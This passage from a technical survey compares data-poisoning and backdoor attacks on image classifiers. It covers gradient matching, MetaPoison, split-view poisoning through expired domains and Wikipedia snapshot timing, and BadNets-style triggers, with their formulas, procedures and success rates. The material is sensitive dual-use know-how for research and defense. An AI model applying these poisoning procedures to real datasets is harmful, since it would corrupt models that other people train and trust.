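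On TinyImageNet, however, Bullseye Polytope succeeded in 44% of trials, ahead of gradient matching at 32%. Feature collision succeeded in 4% and Convex Polytope in none. With only 25 trials per attack, the 12-point gap could easily be chance, but Bullseye Polytope's 11 successes are too many to dismiss as ordinary errors. Poisons made for one set of features can therefore sometimes work even when the model is trained from scratch.

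The reason this happened on TinyImageNet and not on CIFAR-10 is unclear. Aghakhani and colleagues point to the larger images. It may also have helped that the attacker's surrogate had the same design as the victim's network, although Bullseye Polytope succeeded only 3% of the time on CIFAR-10 with a matching design. The attacker's share of the target class may matter too. The 250 poisons in TinyImageNet made up 0.25% of the training set but half of the target class, while the 500 in CIFAR-10 made up a tenth of their target class.

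## How far can an attack go when one class must hold all its poisons?

An attacker who can only alter existing images of the target class can poison at most a fraction $n_y/N$ of the training set, where $n_y$ is the number of images in the class and $N$ is the number in the training set. In a balanced dataset, this limit is 1 divided by the number of classes. A poison budget of 1%, common in CIFAR-10 experiments, uses only a tenth of one CIFAR-10 class, but it exceeds an entire class in a balanced dataset with more than 100 classes.

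| Dataset | Ceiling for an average class | Images in a 1% budget | Classes needed to hold them |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 500 | 0.1 |
| TinyImageNet | 0.5% | 1,000 | 2 |
| ImageNet-1K | 0.1% | 12,812 | 10 |
| ImageNet-6K | 0.017% | 78,044 | 60 |

For the smallest ImageNet-1K class, with 732 training images, the ceiling is only 0.057%.

A clean-label attacker who can also contribute new pictures can make the class bigger. Adding 1,281 altered dog pictures to an average-sized ImageNet-1K class would use a budget of 0.1% and leave every original dog picture untouched. But if the dataset's builders stop at a fixed number of images per class, each new picture takes the place of another, and the class size again limits the number of poisons.

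An attacker who can relabel images from other classes is not limited by the size of the target class, although the total number of poisons still matters. Schneider and colleagues point out that earlier backdoors needed hundreds of poisons for one target class, and that putting that many in every class would poison more than 10% of the dataset.

### Gradient matching

Feature collision mostly fails when training starts from random weights. *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) introduced gradient matching for this case and tested it on ImageNet-1K.

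The gradient of a loss gives, for each weight, how fast the loss rises as that weight increases. At each training step, the trainer moves the weights slightly against the gradient. If the attacker could add the parrot photograph to the training set with the label "dog", these steps would lead the network to classify the parrot as a dog. A clean-label attacker can't do that, but can alter pictures of dogs until training on them moves the weights in a similar direction.

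Let $a$ be the gradient for the victim image $x_t$ with the label the attacker wants, and $p$ the sum of the gradients for the poisons, where $\Delta_i$ is the change to image $x_i$:

$$a=\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}(x_t,y_{\text{adv}}),\qquad p=\sum_i\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}(x_i+\Delta_i,\,y_i).$$

The attacker then minimises

$$\mathcal{B}=1-\frac{\langle a,p\rangle}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert p\rVert}.$$

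The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. $\mathcal{B}$ is 0 when they point in the same direction, 1 when they are at right angles and 2 when they point in opposite directions. It leaves out their lengths, because these vary so much during training that matching them throughout is infeasible.

To see why this helps the attacker, let $g$ be the gradient that the trainer follows. A small step of size $\alpha$ changes the attacker's loss by about $-\alpha\langle a,g\rangle$, so the loss falls whenever the angle $\gamma$ between $a$ and $g$ is less than 90 degrees. With larger steps, the curvature of the loss can cancel the gain. Geiping and colleagues show that the attacker's loss still falls if

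$$\alpha K<\cos\gamma\,\frac{\lVert a\rVert}{\lVert g\rVert},$$

where $K$ limits how quickly $a$ can change as the weights move. (Their proposition prints the ratio of lengths upside down, but their proof leads to this version.) If the angle stays clearly below 90 degrees from some point in training onward, $a$ shrinks to zero. The network then settles where the attacker's loss has stopped falling, although the proof doesn't guarantee that the loss is low enough to change the prediction.

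There is a gap between this result and the objective. The attacker aligns $a$ with the gradient of the poisons, but $g$ also includes the clean images. If the poisons make up a share $\epsilon$ of the training set, and $\bar p$ and $\bar c$ are the average gradients of the poisons and the clean images, then

$$\langle a,g\rangle=\epsilon\,\langle a,\bar p\rangle+(1-\epsilon)\,\langle a,\bar c\rangle.$$

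At the ImageNet-1K ceiling, $\epsilon$ is about 0.001, so the clean images have roughly 1,000 times as much weight. Training on them also tends to work against the attack. When Geiping and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a common 18-layer network, on clean data, the alignment with $a$ started positive but turned negative. With poisons, it stayed positive throughout training. The poisons may be able to outweigh so many clean images because an image the network already classifies confidently has a gradient close to zero.

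The attack has five steps:

1. Take a network already trained on clean data, and choose a victim image and a target class.
2. Select training images whose label is the target class, up to the budget.
3. Change their pixels at random, within the permitted limit.
4. Shift, crop or mirror the altered images at random, as a trainer would, then adjust the pixels to reduce $\mathcal{B}$. Do this 250 times.
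5. Repeat from eight random starts and keep the poisons with the lowest $\mathcal{B}$.

The second step subjects the attack to the ceiling. In feature collision, the poisons must come from the target class, but this objective works with any labels $y_i$, so an attacker could also draw poisons from other classes. Dogs are still a natural choice, because training on a picture labelled "dog" already raises the network's score for that class.

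In CIFAR-10 tests, including the random shifts in the fourth step raised the attack's success rate from 32.5% to 91%, provided the trainer also shifted and mirrored images. The attacker had a 1% budget and could change each colour value by up to 16 steps.

Geiping and colleagues tested whether the gradient objective itself makes a difference by replacing it with the older collision objectives and keeping the rest of the procedure the same. On ResNet-18, gradient matching succeeded 90% of the time, compared with 3.75% for Bullseye Polytope and 1.25% for Poison Frogs. On a small six-layer network with changes of up to 32 steps, the success rates were 86%, 79% and 53%, respectively. Collisions can therefore survive training from scratch in a shallow network if the attacker may alter the images heavily.

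### Eight successes in ten on ImageNet

For the ImageNet tests, Geiping and colleagues drew ten random pairs, each with a victim image and a target class. In one, they wanted the network to classify an otter as a Labrador retriever; in another, a burrito as a plunger. For each pair, they made one set of poisons and trained one new network.

With a budget of 0.05% and changes of at most 8 steps, the attack succeeded on eight of ten ResNet-18 networks (80%), which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 45% to 97%. The attack also worked on other designs, including the compact MobileNet-v2, with a 0.1% budget and changes of up to 16 steps.

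Making the poisons took less than four hours on graphics processors, and the attacker could use a public pretrained network instead of training one. Geiping and colleagues estimate that an earlier attack, which simulates steps of the victim's training, would have needed more than 500 days of processor time.

They also tried Google's Cloud AutoML, a service that trains a classifier on a customer's images without revealing the network. They used only the otter, with a 0.1% budget and larger changes of up to 32 steps. "Labrador retriever" ranked among the service's five most likely classes in all five training runs, but first in only one.

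A 0.1% budget on ImageNet-1K is 1,281 images, the size of an average class. If the Labrador class has 1,300 images, the most of any class, poisoning 1,281 of them would leave only 19 clean. A class with fewer than 1,281 images couldn't supply the full budget. Geiping and colleagues describe the budget only as a share of the dataset and never mention that it amounts to a whole class.

It is therefore unclear whether a network poisoned at that level still recognises ordinary Labradors. Geiping and colleagues found that accuracy on CIFAR-10 was about 0.1 percentage points lower with poisons than without, but 90% of the target class was clean in that test. On ImageNet, overall accuracy would hardly change if the network became worse at recognising one class.

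The result at 0.05% is more informative about the ceiling. The attack needed only about 640 poisons, or half an average class, so the ceiling did not prevent it in a dataset of 1,000 classes.

### Does the share or the number of poisons matter?

In ImageNet-6K, poisoning every image in an average class would use only a third of that 0.05% budget, but that would be about 1,300 images, twice as many as the attack used. Whether the attack could still work depends on whether it needs a certain share of the dataset or a certain number of images.

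There is some evidence that the poisoned share of the training set is not decisive. On CIFAR-10, 500 poisons (1% of the training set) with changes of at most 8 steps succeeded in 45% of trials on ResNet-18. On ImageNet, a similar number of poisons did at least as well, though they made up a share only a twentieth as large. But ImageNet pictures are much larger, which gives the attacker more pixels to alter, so the two results aren't cleanly comparable.

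There is also a theoretical reason to think the number matters more. The clean images that counteract the attack most are probably those that resemble the victim, such as other otters, and a dataset with more classes doesn't necessarily contain more otters.

Geiping and colleagues tested what happens when the trainer collects only part of the data, for example 300 of 1,000 poisoned pictures that an attacker has posted online. They removed ImageNet images at random, clean and poisoned alike. The attack succeeded in all five runs with half the data removed and in three of five with 70% removed. Random removal reduced the number of poisons but not their share, so the results suggest that the attack can work with fewer images. They didn't run the test that would matter most for ImageNet-6K, in which the number of poisons stays fixed while thousands of classes are added.

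### From one photograph to other views

The limit is a bigger obstacle if the attacker wants to cause several errors. In further CIFAR-10 tests, Geiping and colleagues optimised one set of poisons for several randomly chosen victim images from the same class.

| Victim images | Budget | Success rate per image |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 90% |
| 2 | 1% | 65% |
| 4 | 1% | 36% |
| 4 | 4% | 65% |
| 4 | 6% | 46% |
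| 16 | 4% | 18% |

Four victims sharing a 4% budget had as many poisons each as one victim with 1%, but the success rate was 25 points lower. Raising the budget to 6%, or 3,000 of the target class's 5,000 images, didn't help. The victims had little in common apart from their class, so the poisons had to match several gradients at once.

An attack can more easily target several images at once when the images are similar. In *Can Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks Generalize?*, Chen, Dutta and colleagues (2024) gave the attacker some photographs of a car or a bird species, then tested the trained network on other photographs of the same car or species. They trained the networks from scratch on CIFAR-10, whereas the earlier Bullseye Polytope experiment with views of a car used frozen feature layers. The attacker could poison 1% of the training images and change each pixel value by up to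 16 steps.

Chen and colleagues changed the objective to

$$\mathcal{B}\times\lVert a-p\rVert^2,$$

where $a$ and $p$ are now average gradients over the known photographs and the poisons. The second factor also penalises differences in length, which the cosine ignores. They also retrained the surrogate on the poisoned data four times while optimising the poisons, so that the poisons could adapt to their own effect. The table gives the success rate on photographs that the attacker had not used.

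| Victim and network | Feature collision | Cosine objective | Combined objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car, ResNet-18 | 28% | 82% | 90% |
| Car, small network | 48% | 30% | 76% |
| Bird species, ResNet-18 | 15% | 60% | 71% |
| Bird species, small network | 24% | 14% | 51% |

Without poisons, at most about 1% of these photographs ended up in the class the attacker wanted. The cosine objective already generalises fairly well on ResNet-18, and the new objective helps most on the small network. Species are harder than cars, as one would expect, since two birds of a species differ more than two views of one car. The bird results may also be somewhat atypical, because Chen and colleagues used only the 20 of 200 species that a CIFAR-10 network recognised best.

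The attack depends on the attacker correctly guessing how the trainer processes the images. With ResNet-18 and the car, success fell from 90% to 34% when the attacker planned for random shifts and mirroring but the trainer didn't use them. Knowing the network design mattered less, since poisons made on VGG11, an older design, still succeeded 80% of the time on ResNet-18.

Each of these attacks used 500 poisons, which would be about 40% of an average ImageNet-1K class. One ImageNet class might therefore hold enough images to attack a single object or species, but Chen and colleagues tested only CIFAR-10 networks. None of their attacks came close to making a network misclassify every bird.

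### Could a real attacker fill one class?

All these experiments start with the attacker already in control of the chosen training images. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues investigated how someone could get that control.

Many large datasets are only lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the images separately. LAION-400M, for example, lists about 408 million addresses. When a domain name expires, anyone can buy it and put a different image at the old address, while the caption in the list stays the same. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the trainer downloads a different image from the one the dataset's builders saw.

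At 2023 prices, less than $60 a year bought control of at least 0.01% of the images in each dataset studied. For $1,000, an attacker could control at least 0.05% of LAION-400M, about 200,000 images, or 0.61% of FaceScrub, an older collection of celebrity faces. Even on the day COYO-700M came out, $1,000 would have bought control of 0.1% of its images, because some domains had expired while its builders were still collecting images.

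Carlini and colleagues bought six domains per dataset to count downloads, without serving any poisoned images. They recorded at least ten downloads a month of LAION-400M and 29 of the smaller CC-3M. They also looked for signs that someone had already used this attack on either dataset, and found none.

A second route is to edit a website just before someone copies it. Wikipedia publishes regular snapshots of its articles and copies them in a fixed order, so an attacker can usually predict to within about 30 minutes when a given article will be copied. Editors may later reverse a malicious edit, but it stays in the snapshot. Carlini and colleagues estimate that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English Wikipedia articles this way, although edit limits and account blocks would probably reduce that share. This mainly threatens language models, but some image datasets also list pictures from Wikipedia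 articles.

Dataset builders can prevent split-view poisoning by publishing a cryptographic hash of each image, a short code that changes if the file changes. Six of the datasets now include hashes, but harmless resizing also changes the code. Of the 3.3 million original images in CC-3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their hashes. Three large datasets released after Carlini and colleagues first shared their findings still had no hashes. The paper's reviewers objected that the attack works only where standard integrity checks are missing. Carlini and colleagues agreed, but replied that every large dataset of the past decade lacked these checks.

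Even so, the attacker may not be able to concentrate poisons in one class. Someone who controls a random 0.05% of the images in a dataset like ImageNet-1K has about 640 images, the same number that Geiping and colleagues used, but on average fewer than one per class. By this argument, poisons from the web will be scattered across classes, and attacks that need them in one class will fail because too few land there.

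The argument holds only for an attacker who buys domains without looking at the captions. The lists are public, so the attacker can search them first. Carlini and colleagues chose ten ImageNet class names, such as "apple", and found 1,000 images for each whose captions contained the name. The domains hosting these images were all for sale, at a total cost of no more than $1,000. However, they picked names that were common on cheap domains, so rarer classes may be harder to buy. An image with "apple" in its caption also may not show an apple.

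To test the effect, they replaced the 1,000 images for each name with copies of one unrelated picture in their own copy of LAION-400M. They then trained a CLIP model, which learns to match images with captions and can classify a picture by finding the class name that fits it best. The attack succeeded for six of the ten pictures. Each set of 1,000 poisons was only 0.00025% of the dataset. (The paper's appendix gives a tenth of that, apparently by mistake.)

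These were not clean-label poisons, since a person who saw the picture next to its caption would notice the mismatch, but nobody can check hundreds of millions of pairs by hand. Someone who buys an expired domain can put any picture under an "apple" caption, which amounts to relabelling the picture. The attacker is therefore limited by the number of suitable captions on the domains they can buy, rather than by the number of apple pictures that exist.

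If people check a dataset's labels, the attacker must again use clean-label poisons, and the size of the class limits how many there can be. Expired domains are unlikely to supply half a class. They hosted only 0.71% of the images in LAION-400M, and if that share is similar for every subject, buying all of them would give the attacker less than 1% of any class. A class whose pictures come mostly from a few abandoned websites would be an exception. Otherwise, the attacker needs a method that can use poisons from many classes, and could then buy whichever domains offer the most images for the money.

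## What changes when an attack without a trigger draws poisons from every class?

An attacker who spreads poisons across many classes can't rely on feature collision. Huang and colleagues' MetaPoison attack can use poisons from any class because the attacker chooses the pixels by simulating training instead of copying the victim image's features.

### Looking two training steps ahead

The attacker wants poisons that will make the finished network give the victim image $x_t$ the label $y_{\text{adv}}$. This means solving one optimisation problem inside another:

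$$\min_{X_p}\;\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}\bigl(x_t,y_{\text{adv}};\theta^*(X_p)\bigr),\qquad \theta^*(X_p)=\arg\min_\theta\;\mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}(X_c\cup X_p,Y;\theta).$$

On the right, the trainer finds the weights $\theta^*$ that best fit the clean images $X_c$ and the poisons $X_p$ to their correct labels $Y$. On the left, the attacker chooses the pixels of the poisons so that these weights misclassify the victim image. Solving this exactly would require tracing every pixel's effect through a whole training run, which is infeasible for a deep network.

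MetaPoison traces the effect through only two training steps. Starting from some weights $\theta_0$, the attacker computes

$$\theta_1=\theta_0-\alpha\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}(\theta_0),\qquad \theta_2=\theta_1-\alpha\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}(\theta_1),$$

and then changes the pixels in the direction that lowers the adversarial loss at $\theta_2$. Simulating a single step gave weaker poisons, while anything from two to nine steps worked about equally well.

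Poisons made for one network at one point in its training don't work on a newly initialized network. Huang and colleagues therefore used 24 surrogate models, each at a different epoch. For each update of the poisons' pixels, they averaged the adversarial loss over all 24, then trained each surrogate for one more epoch on clean data. When a surrogate reached the last epoch, they restarted it with new random weights. Poisons made with only one surrogate were ineffective, and not restarting the surrogates with new weights lowered the success rate from 60% to 51%. With 60 updates, making 500 poisons for CIFAR-10 took about six hours on a GPU.

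On average, the two simulated steps moved the surrogates' predictions for the victim image only slightly toward misclassification, not far enough to cause it. The attack works because these small shifts add up over thousands of real training steps.

The poisons' labels $Y$ appear only in the trainer's problem and the label $y_{\text{adv}}$ only in the attacker's, so they need not match. The attacker can choose the origin, source and target classes separately, and the optimisation then searches for pixel changes that help. Such changes may not exist for every combination of classes.

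### Altering birds to hide a bird

For self-concealment, where any wrong answer counts as a success, Huang and colleagues changed the adversarial loss to $-\ln(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct label. They used a 10% budget and trained 20 networks for each of two classes. The success rate was 100% for birds and 95% for airplanes. The wrong answers were spread over several classes, and none was clearly the most common.

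That budget used up every training image of the class, so the networks were trained on no unaltered birds and may have become worse at recognising birds in general. In the collision experiments, where the attacker altered dogs or frogs, overall accuracy changed little at smaller budgets but more at 10%.

A later experiment suggests that self-concealment doesn't require poisoning the whole class. In *First-Order Efficient General-Purpose Clean-Label Data Poisoning*, Zheng and Li altered airplane images so that networks would misclassify other airplanes. They apparently used their default budget of 1%, and succeeded in 96.7% of attempts across three network designs. They made the poisons on only one of these, but allowed changes of up to 16 steps per colour value, twice the limit Huang and colleagues used.

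Their method starts from the weight change that would make the network misclassify the victim image. The attacker then alters the poisons so that the same change would also lower the training loss on them, which encourages training to make that change. This is closely related to gradient matching because it increases the overlap between the poisons' gradient and the gradient the attacker wants. On the larger networks, the method took about half as long per update as MetaPoison.

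In their other tests, Zheng and Li blended a faint copy of the victim image into each poison, but they left it out of the self-concealment tests. An airplane picture labeled "airplane" that contains traces of the victim would teach the network to classify the victim correctly.

### Ten classes, one chosen label

Huang and colleagues proposed multiclass poisoning for datasets in which a single class is too small to hold enough poisons. They tested it on CIFAR-10, altering 500 images in each of the ten classes, again a 10% budget. The victims were birds, and they tried each of the nine other labels as the target, training 60 networks for each. On average, 40% to 50% of the networks gave the victim the target label, and for most of the nine labels, the target was the most common prediction.

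Ordinary errors can't explain much of this, so the attacker clearly had some control over the outcome. One network in these experiments reached about 80% accuracy on clean data, so on average it would assign about 2% of images to any particular wrong class.

It is much less clear that the poisons from other classes contributed. When the target class was dog, 500 of the 5,000 poisons were dogs. In the single-class experiments, 500 poisons gave success rates of 40% to 90%, depending on the network and the pair of classes. The additional 4,500 poisons produced no obvious improvement. However, the figures aren't directly comparable, because the single-class figures cover only two pairs of classes and the multiclass figure is an average over nine target labels.

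Huang and colleagues report no single-class run that matches the multiclass experiment. A fair comparison would use the same birds, networks and target labels, and would test the 500 dog poisons alone, the other 4,500 poisons alone, and 5,000 dog poisons. The experiment shows that an attack with mixed poisons can work. CIFAR-10 has enough dogs to supply all 5,000 poisons, so the experiment doesn't show that mixing classes gets around a limit on class size.

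In ImageNet-1K, where that limit matters more, a 1% budget spread evenly over all classes would be about 13 images per class. An attacker could collect these more easily than a whole class, but MetaPoison needs too much compute to test at that scale.

Huang and colleagues also made 5,000 dog poisons together and used a random 500 of them. These worked better than 500 poisons made as a complete set. The poisons evidently don't depend on every other poison being present, which is encouraging for an attacker who can't control which ones the trainer collects, although this test involved only one class.

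Spreading poisons across classes also makes them harder to limit by class. Huang and colleagues recommend that no single source should supply a large share of the dataset, or even of one class. An attacker who puts all 5,000 poisons among the dogs supplies that entire class, but would supply only a tenth of each class by spreading them evenly. Checking a source's share of each class would then reveal no more than checking its share of the whole dataset.

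### Why the training label still matters

The last-layer calculation used for feature collision can also show how much a poison with the wrong label helps the attacker. The cross-entropy gradient for the weights of class $k$ is

$$(q_k-\mathbb{1}[k=y])\,f(x),$$

where, as before, $q_k$ is the predicted probability, $y$ the training label and $f(x)$ the list of features. Suppose there are only three classes, and the network gives the parrot 0.9 for bird and 0.05 each for dog and frog. The attacker wants the gradient that the parrot would produce with the label "dog". Now let a poison have exactly the parrot's features, so that only its label can differ. The middle columns of the table give the factor in front of $f(x)$. A negative factor means that training raises the score for that class.

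| Poison's training label | Bird | Dog | Frog | Cosine with the desired gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.90 | −0.95 | 0.05 | 1 |
| frog | 0.90 | 0.05 | −0.95 | 0.42 |
| bird | −0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 | −0.84 |

The frog poison has a positive cosine only because it lowers the parrot's score for "bird". It does not raise the score for "dog".

Mixing poisons with several wrong labels doesn't solve the problem, because the dog score still falls slightly. With ten classes and the remaining 0.1 of probability divided equally among the nine wrong ones, one poison from each of the eight classes other than bird and dog gives a combined cosine of about 0.62. This is higher than for any one of them, because they all push the parrot away from "bird" while their other effects point in different directions. Such a mixture could stop the network from recognising the parrot without making it choose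 "dog", so the cosine alone can overstate how useful these poisons are.

These numbers are only illustrative. Real poisons from other classes may not share the parrot's features, and the probabilities change throughout training. More importantly, the last layer holds only some of the weights.

In an earlier layer, a weight's gradient depends on the incoming signal from the image and on the error passed back from the layers above. The label fixes only the error at the output, while the attacker can influence the rest through the pixels. Training on a picture labelled "frog" could weaken an early pattern detector that helps the network recognise the parrot as a bird, or change that detector so that the parrot's features look more like a dog's.

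Self-concealment is evidence that such effects are real. Altered birds made networks misclassify other birds almost every time, which training the last layer on the poisons can't explain by itself. If the features of a poison labelled "bird" overlap positively with the victim's, as is usual in networks that set negative features to zero, a training step on the poison can only change the last layer in a way that raises the victim's bird score relative to the others. The poisons must therefore have worked through earlier layers, or by changing how the networks learned from the rest of the data. Huang and colleagues also found that the features of successful MetaPoison images in a fine-tuning attack did not collide with the victim's.

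Geiping and colleagues include every layer in their gradient-matching objective, so their method could in principle exploit the same effects. But they report no test with poisons from random or third classes, even in the appendix. Such a test would directly measure how much the deeper layers can compensate for the wrong label.

### Altering the whole training set

An attacker who wants to ruin a classifier's overall accuracy doesn't need to make it assign a particular label to a particular image. *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* (Fowl, Chiang and colleagues, 2021) alters every image in the training set and leaves all labels correct. The method's intended users include social media companies that want to make scraped photographs useless for training.

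The method uses adversarial examples, which are images with small changes that make an already trained network misclassify them. In the simplest version, the attacker changes each image to increase that network's loss. In the class-targeted version, the attacker pairs each class with a different one and changes all its images to make the network assign them to that other class. For example, the network might classify all the dog images as cats, while they still look like dogs to a person and keep the label "dog".

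On CIFAR-10, changes of at most 8 steps reduced the accuracy of ResNet-18 from 94.56% to 6.25%, below the 10% expected from random guessing. On ImageNet, the simple version lowered accuracy from 66.56% to 36.63%, and the class-targeted version lowered it to 1.45%. Fowl and colleagues think the simple version is weaker on ImageNet because there are so many classes. When images from each of the thousand classes can be pushed toward any other class, many end up pushed toward the same few. The added patterns then don't help the new network distinguish the labels, so it doesn't learn them. Pairing each class with a fixed target class makes the patterns useful for distinguishing the labels.

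The networks fit the altered images with almost 100% accuracy but learned the wrong associations. If the altered dogs contain patterns typical of cats, the network learns to associate those patterns with the label "dog" and then classifies clean cats as dogs. Fowl and colleagues found these confusions in the class-targeted attack. When they gave the altered images the labels that the original network assigned to them, accuracy rose from 6.25% to 75.69%. Random noise of the same size left accuracy at 90.52%, so the damage depends on what the changes contain.

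Most of the attack's effect disappears when part of the training set stays clean. The table compares networks trained on the clean part alone with networks trained on the clean part plus the poisons.

| Clean share | CIFAR-10, clean part only | CIFAR-10, with poisons | ImageNet, clean part only | ImageNet, with poisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 82.30% | 85.34% | 45.18% | 47.81% |
| 20% | 87.90% | 88.23% | 53.48% | 54.24% |
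| 50% | 92.48% | 92.20% | 62.79% | 61.20% |
| 80% | 93.90% | 93.65% | 64.65% | 63.95% |

When only a tenth of CIFAR-10 is clean, the network again reaches 85% accuracy. Adding the poisons changes accuracy by at most about three percentage points in either direction, so they mainly deprive the trainer of useful data. An attacker who alters a fifth of CIFAR-10 lowers accuracy by less than one percentage point.

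Whether each class has clean images of its own may matter more. In a face-recognition test, Fowl and colleagues altered only the photographs of the people they wanted to protect. Accuracy for those people fell from 86% to 8%, so the clean photographs of everyone else evidently did not teach the network to recognise the protected people.

A low poison budget seems to fundamentally limit how much an attack can damage overall accuracy. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023), in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, cite an earlier attack that added poisons equal to 3% of the clean data and lowered ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 5.54 points. They ask whether better poisons could do much more damage or whether some model weights are unreachable.

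Training can settle at weights $w$ only if the gradients of all the training examples cancel out there. If $\epsilon$ is the number of poisons divided by the number of clean examples, and $g_c$ and $g_p$ are their average gradients, this means

$$g_c(w)+\epsilon\,g_p(w)=0.$$

To make training produce chosen weights $w$, the poisons' gradients at $w$ must cancel the gradient of the clean data. In logistic regression, a linear classifier for two classes, the inner product of a poison's gradient with $w$ is never below about −0.28, whatever the poison looks like. If the same product averages 0.028 over the clean data, the attacker needs at least one poison for every ten clean examples to produce $w$. Altering the entire training set avoids this problem, because no clean gradient is left to cancel.

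This limit applies to only one set of weights, so an attacker might find other harmful weights that are easier to reach. Getting a single image misclassified is also a much smaller goal than ruining the whole classifier, which helps explain why targeted attacks succeed with budgets that barely affect overall accuracy.

### Damaging or favouring one class

Some attackers may want a result between these extremes, such as a classifier that fails on every bird but nothing else. Huang and colleagues adapted MetaPoison for this by averaging the adversarial loss over random birds instead of using one victim. The error rate for birds rose by only a few percentage points. An attack on all classes was similarly weak, while attacks on five chosen images reached success rates above 10%. Huang and colleagues suggest that attacking many images demands too much of the same poisons.

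*Towards Class-Oriented Poisoning Attacks Against Neural Networks* (Zhao and Lao, 2020) reports larger effects but gives the attacker more power. The attacker can assign false labels, and the trainer starts from a pretrained network and updates all its layers on a small dataset.

One of their attacks pushes predictions into a single "supplanter" class. The attacker takes an image from another class, strengthens the features of its true class, weakens those of the supplanter class, and gives it the supplanter's label. An unmistakable frog labelled "airplane" is meant to move the boundary further than an ambiguous one would. On CIFAR-10, with fine-tuning sets of 1,000 images, the attack moved more than half of the test images from other classes into the airplane class, about 25 percentage points more than plain label flipping. Automobiles and ships were harder to move than most other classes.

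Their most dramatic result is less realistic, because an ImageNet network was trained further on a single poison, with no clean data to counteract it. After 20 epochs, the network assigned about 86% of images from other classes to the supplanter class, and its accuracy fell from 74.87% to 6.73%.

The other attack uses images from every class to damage one victim class while trying to spare the rest. The attacker alters and relabels images of the victim class. For images from the other classes, the attacker strengthens their true features and keeps their labels correct, which helps the network continue to recognise those classes. Zhao and Lao argue that poisons from one class alone would also affect neighbouring classes.

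The test used CIFAR-10, with truck as the victim class, "airplane" as the false label, and half of the fine-tuning images poisoned. The table shows how much recall fell, in percentage points.

| Poisons | Trucks | Worst-affected other class |
|---|---|---|
| Trucks relabelled, other classes unchanged | 8.0 | 2.7 (dog) |
| Images of every class relabelled | 18.4 | 32.7 (deer) |
| Trucks altered and relabelled, other classes strengthened | 51.1 | 5.3 (deer) |

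Label flipping may have had a weak effect here because of the training method. Zhao and Lao used a low learning rate, so a network that already recognised trucks changed only slowly. In the federated-learning experiments, where the network learned from poisoned data throughout training, relabelling one class could reduce that class's recall to zero.

On ImageNet, Zhao and Lao added 100 poisons to 1,000 clean images, and recall for the victim class fell by 62 points. The other classes were harder to protect than on CIFAR-10. They suggest that one class's features are harder to separate from those of all the others when there are so many classes. The small number of poisons may also have contributed, since 100 images can't cover all 1,000 classes.

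## How do backdoors behave when they cover one, several or all classes?

Without a trigger, Huang and colleagues could raise the error rate for birds by only a few percentage points. A backdoor can affect a whole class much more easily, because the attacker adds a trigger to every image that the attacker wants misclassified.

### The BadNets scheme

Many backdoors follow BadNets, which Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg introduced in 2017. The attacker adds a trigger, a small patch such as a white square of 3 by 3 pixels, to some training images and changes their labels.

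The new labels determine which classes the backdoor covers. Let $\mathcal{G}(y)$ be the class that the attacker wants for a triggered image of class $y$. With one source class, $\mathcal{G}$ applies only to birds, for example, and triggered images of other classes should keep their usual predictions. In a many-to-one backdoor, $\mathcal{G}(y)$ is the same class for every $y$. An all-to-all backdoor usually sends each class to the next one on the list:

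$$\mathcal{G}(y)=(y+1)\bmod K,$$

where the $K$ classes have numbers from 0 to $K-1$. In CIFAR-10's usual order, airplanes become automobiles, automobiles become birds, birds become cats, and so on until trucks, the last class, become airplanes.

Wang, Tian and colleagues (2025) study backdoors with several target classes in *Enhancing All-to-X Backdoor Attacks with Optimized Target Class Mapping*. An all-to-X backdoor divides the source classes into $X$ groups and gives each group its own target class, but uses only one trigger.

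With the all-to-all mapping above, the trigger can only change the prediction for a parrot image to "cat", and an attacker who wants the prediction "dog" has to add the trigger to a picture of a deer. The attacker needs several triggers to choose the predicted class for a given image.

| Backdoor | Triggers | What determines the prediction | Parrot with a trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| One source class (bird) | one | the trigger, if the image shows a bird | dog |
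| Many-to-one | one | the trigger | dog |
| All-to-all | one | the trigger and the image's class | cat |
| All-to-X | one | the trigger and the group that the image's class belongs to | that group's target |
| One trigger per target | one for each target | which trigger the attacker uses | any target |

A many-to-one backdoor needs few poisoned images. In *DSA*, Wang, Li and Wong (2026) reran BadNets with a 0.5% poisoning budget, and at least 96% of attacks succeeded on each of four datasets with 10 to 200 classes.

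### Poisons from one class or from many

An attacker with one target class must still choose which classes the poisoned images come from. Truong and colleagues compared taking them from a single class with taking them from every class except the target. Both versions used the same number of poisoned images, a tenth of the number of images in the target class. The trigger was a black square on the flower photographs and a faint wave pattern on CIFAR-10. The table gives the attack success rates.

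| Network | Flowers, one class | Flowers, many classes | CIFAR-10, one class | CIFAR-10, many classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 54% | 72% | 58% | 97% |
| NasNet | 37% | 71% | 27% | 73% |
| NasNet-Mobile | 13% | 35% | 40% | 85% |

Poisons from many classes worked better in all six comparisons, and accuracy on clean images was about the same either way. Truong and colleagues think the network learns the trigger better when it appears on images from many classes that all lead to the same target. If all the poisons are birds, the network can learn a rule that depends partly on the image showing a bird, whereas the trigger is the main thing that poisons from nine classes have in common.

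The size of the difference may depend on how they scored the attacks. They describe a single test set, with triggered images from every class except the target. If they used it for both versions, most of the test images in the one-class version came from classes with no poisoned training images, which would lower that version's score.

But the backdoor must then have spread beyond the poisoned class, because between 27% and 58% of the attacks succeeded, and one source class supplies only about 11% of such a test set on CIFAR-10. To keep a backdoor from affecting other classes, an attacker would probably have to add triggered images of those classes with their correct labels, so that the network learns to ignore the trigger there.

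FLIP became weaker with more source classes. This doesn't directly contradict the opposite result, because FLIP changes only labels and never puts the trigger on a training image.

### Why one trigger with several targets is harder to learn

In a many-to-one backdoor, the network can ignore everything in the image except the patch. With several targets, it also has to recognise the image's class.

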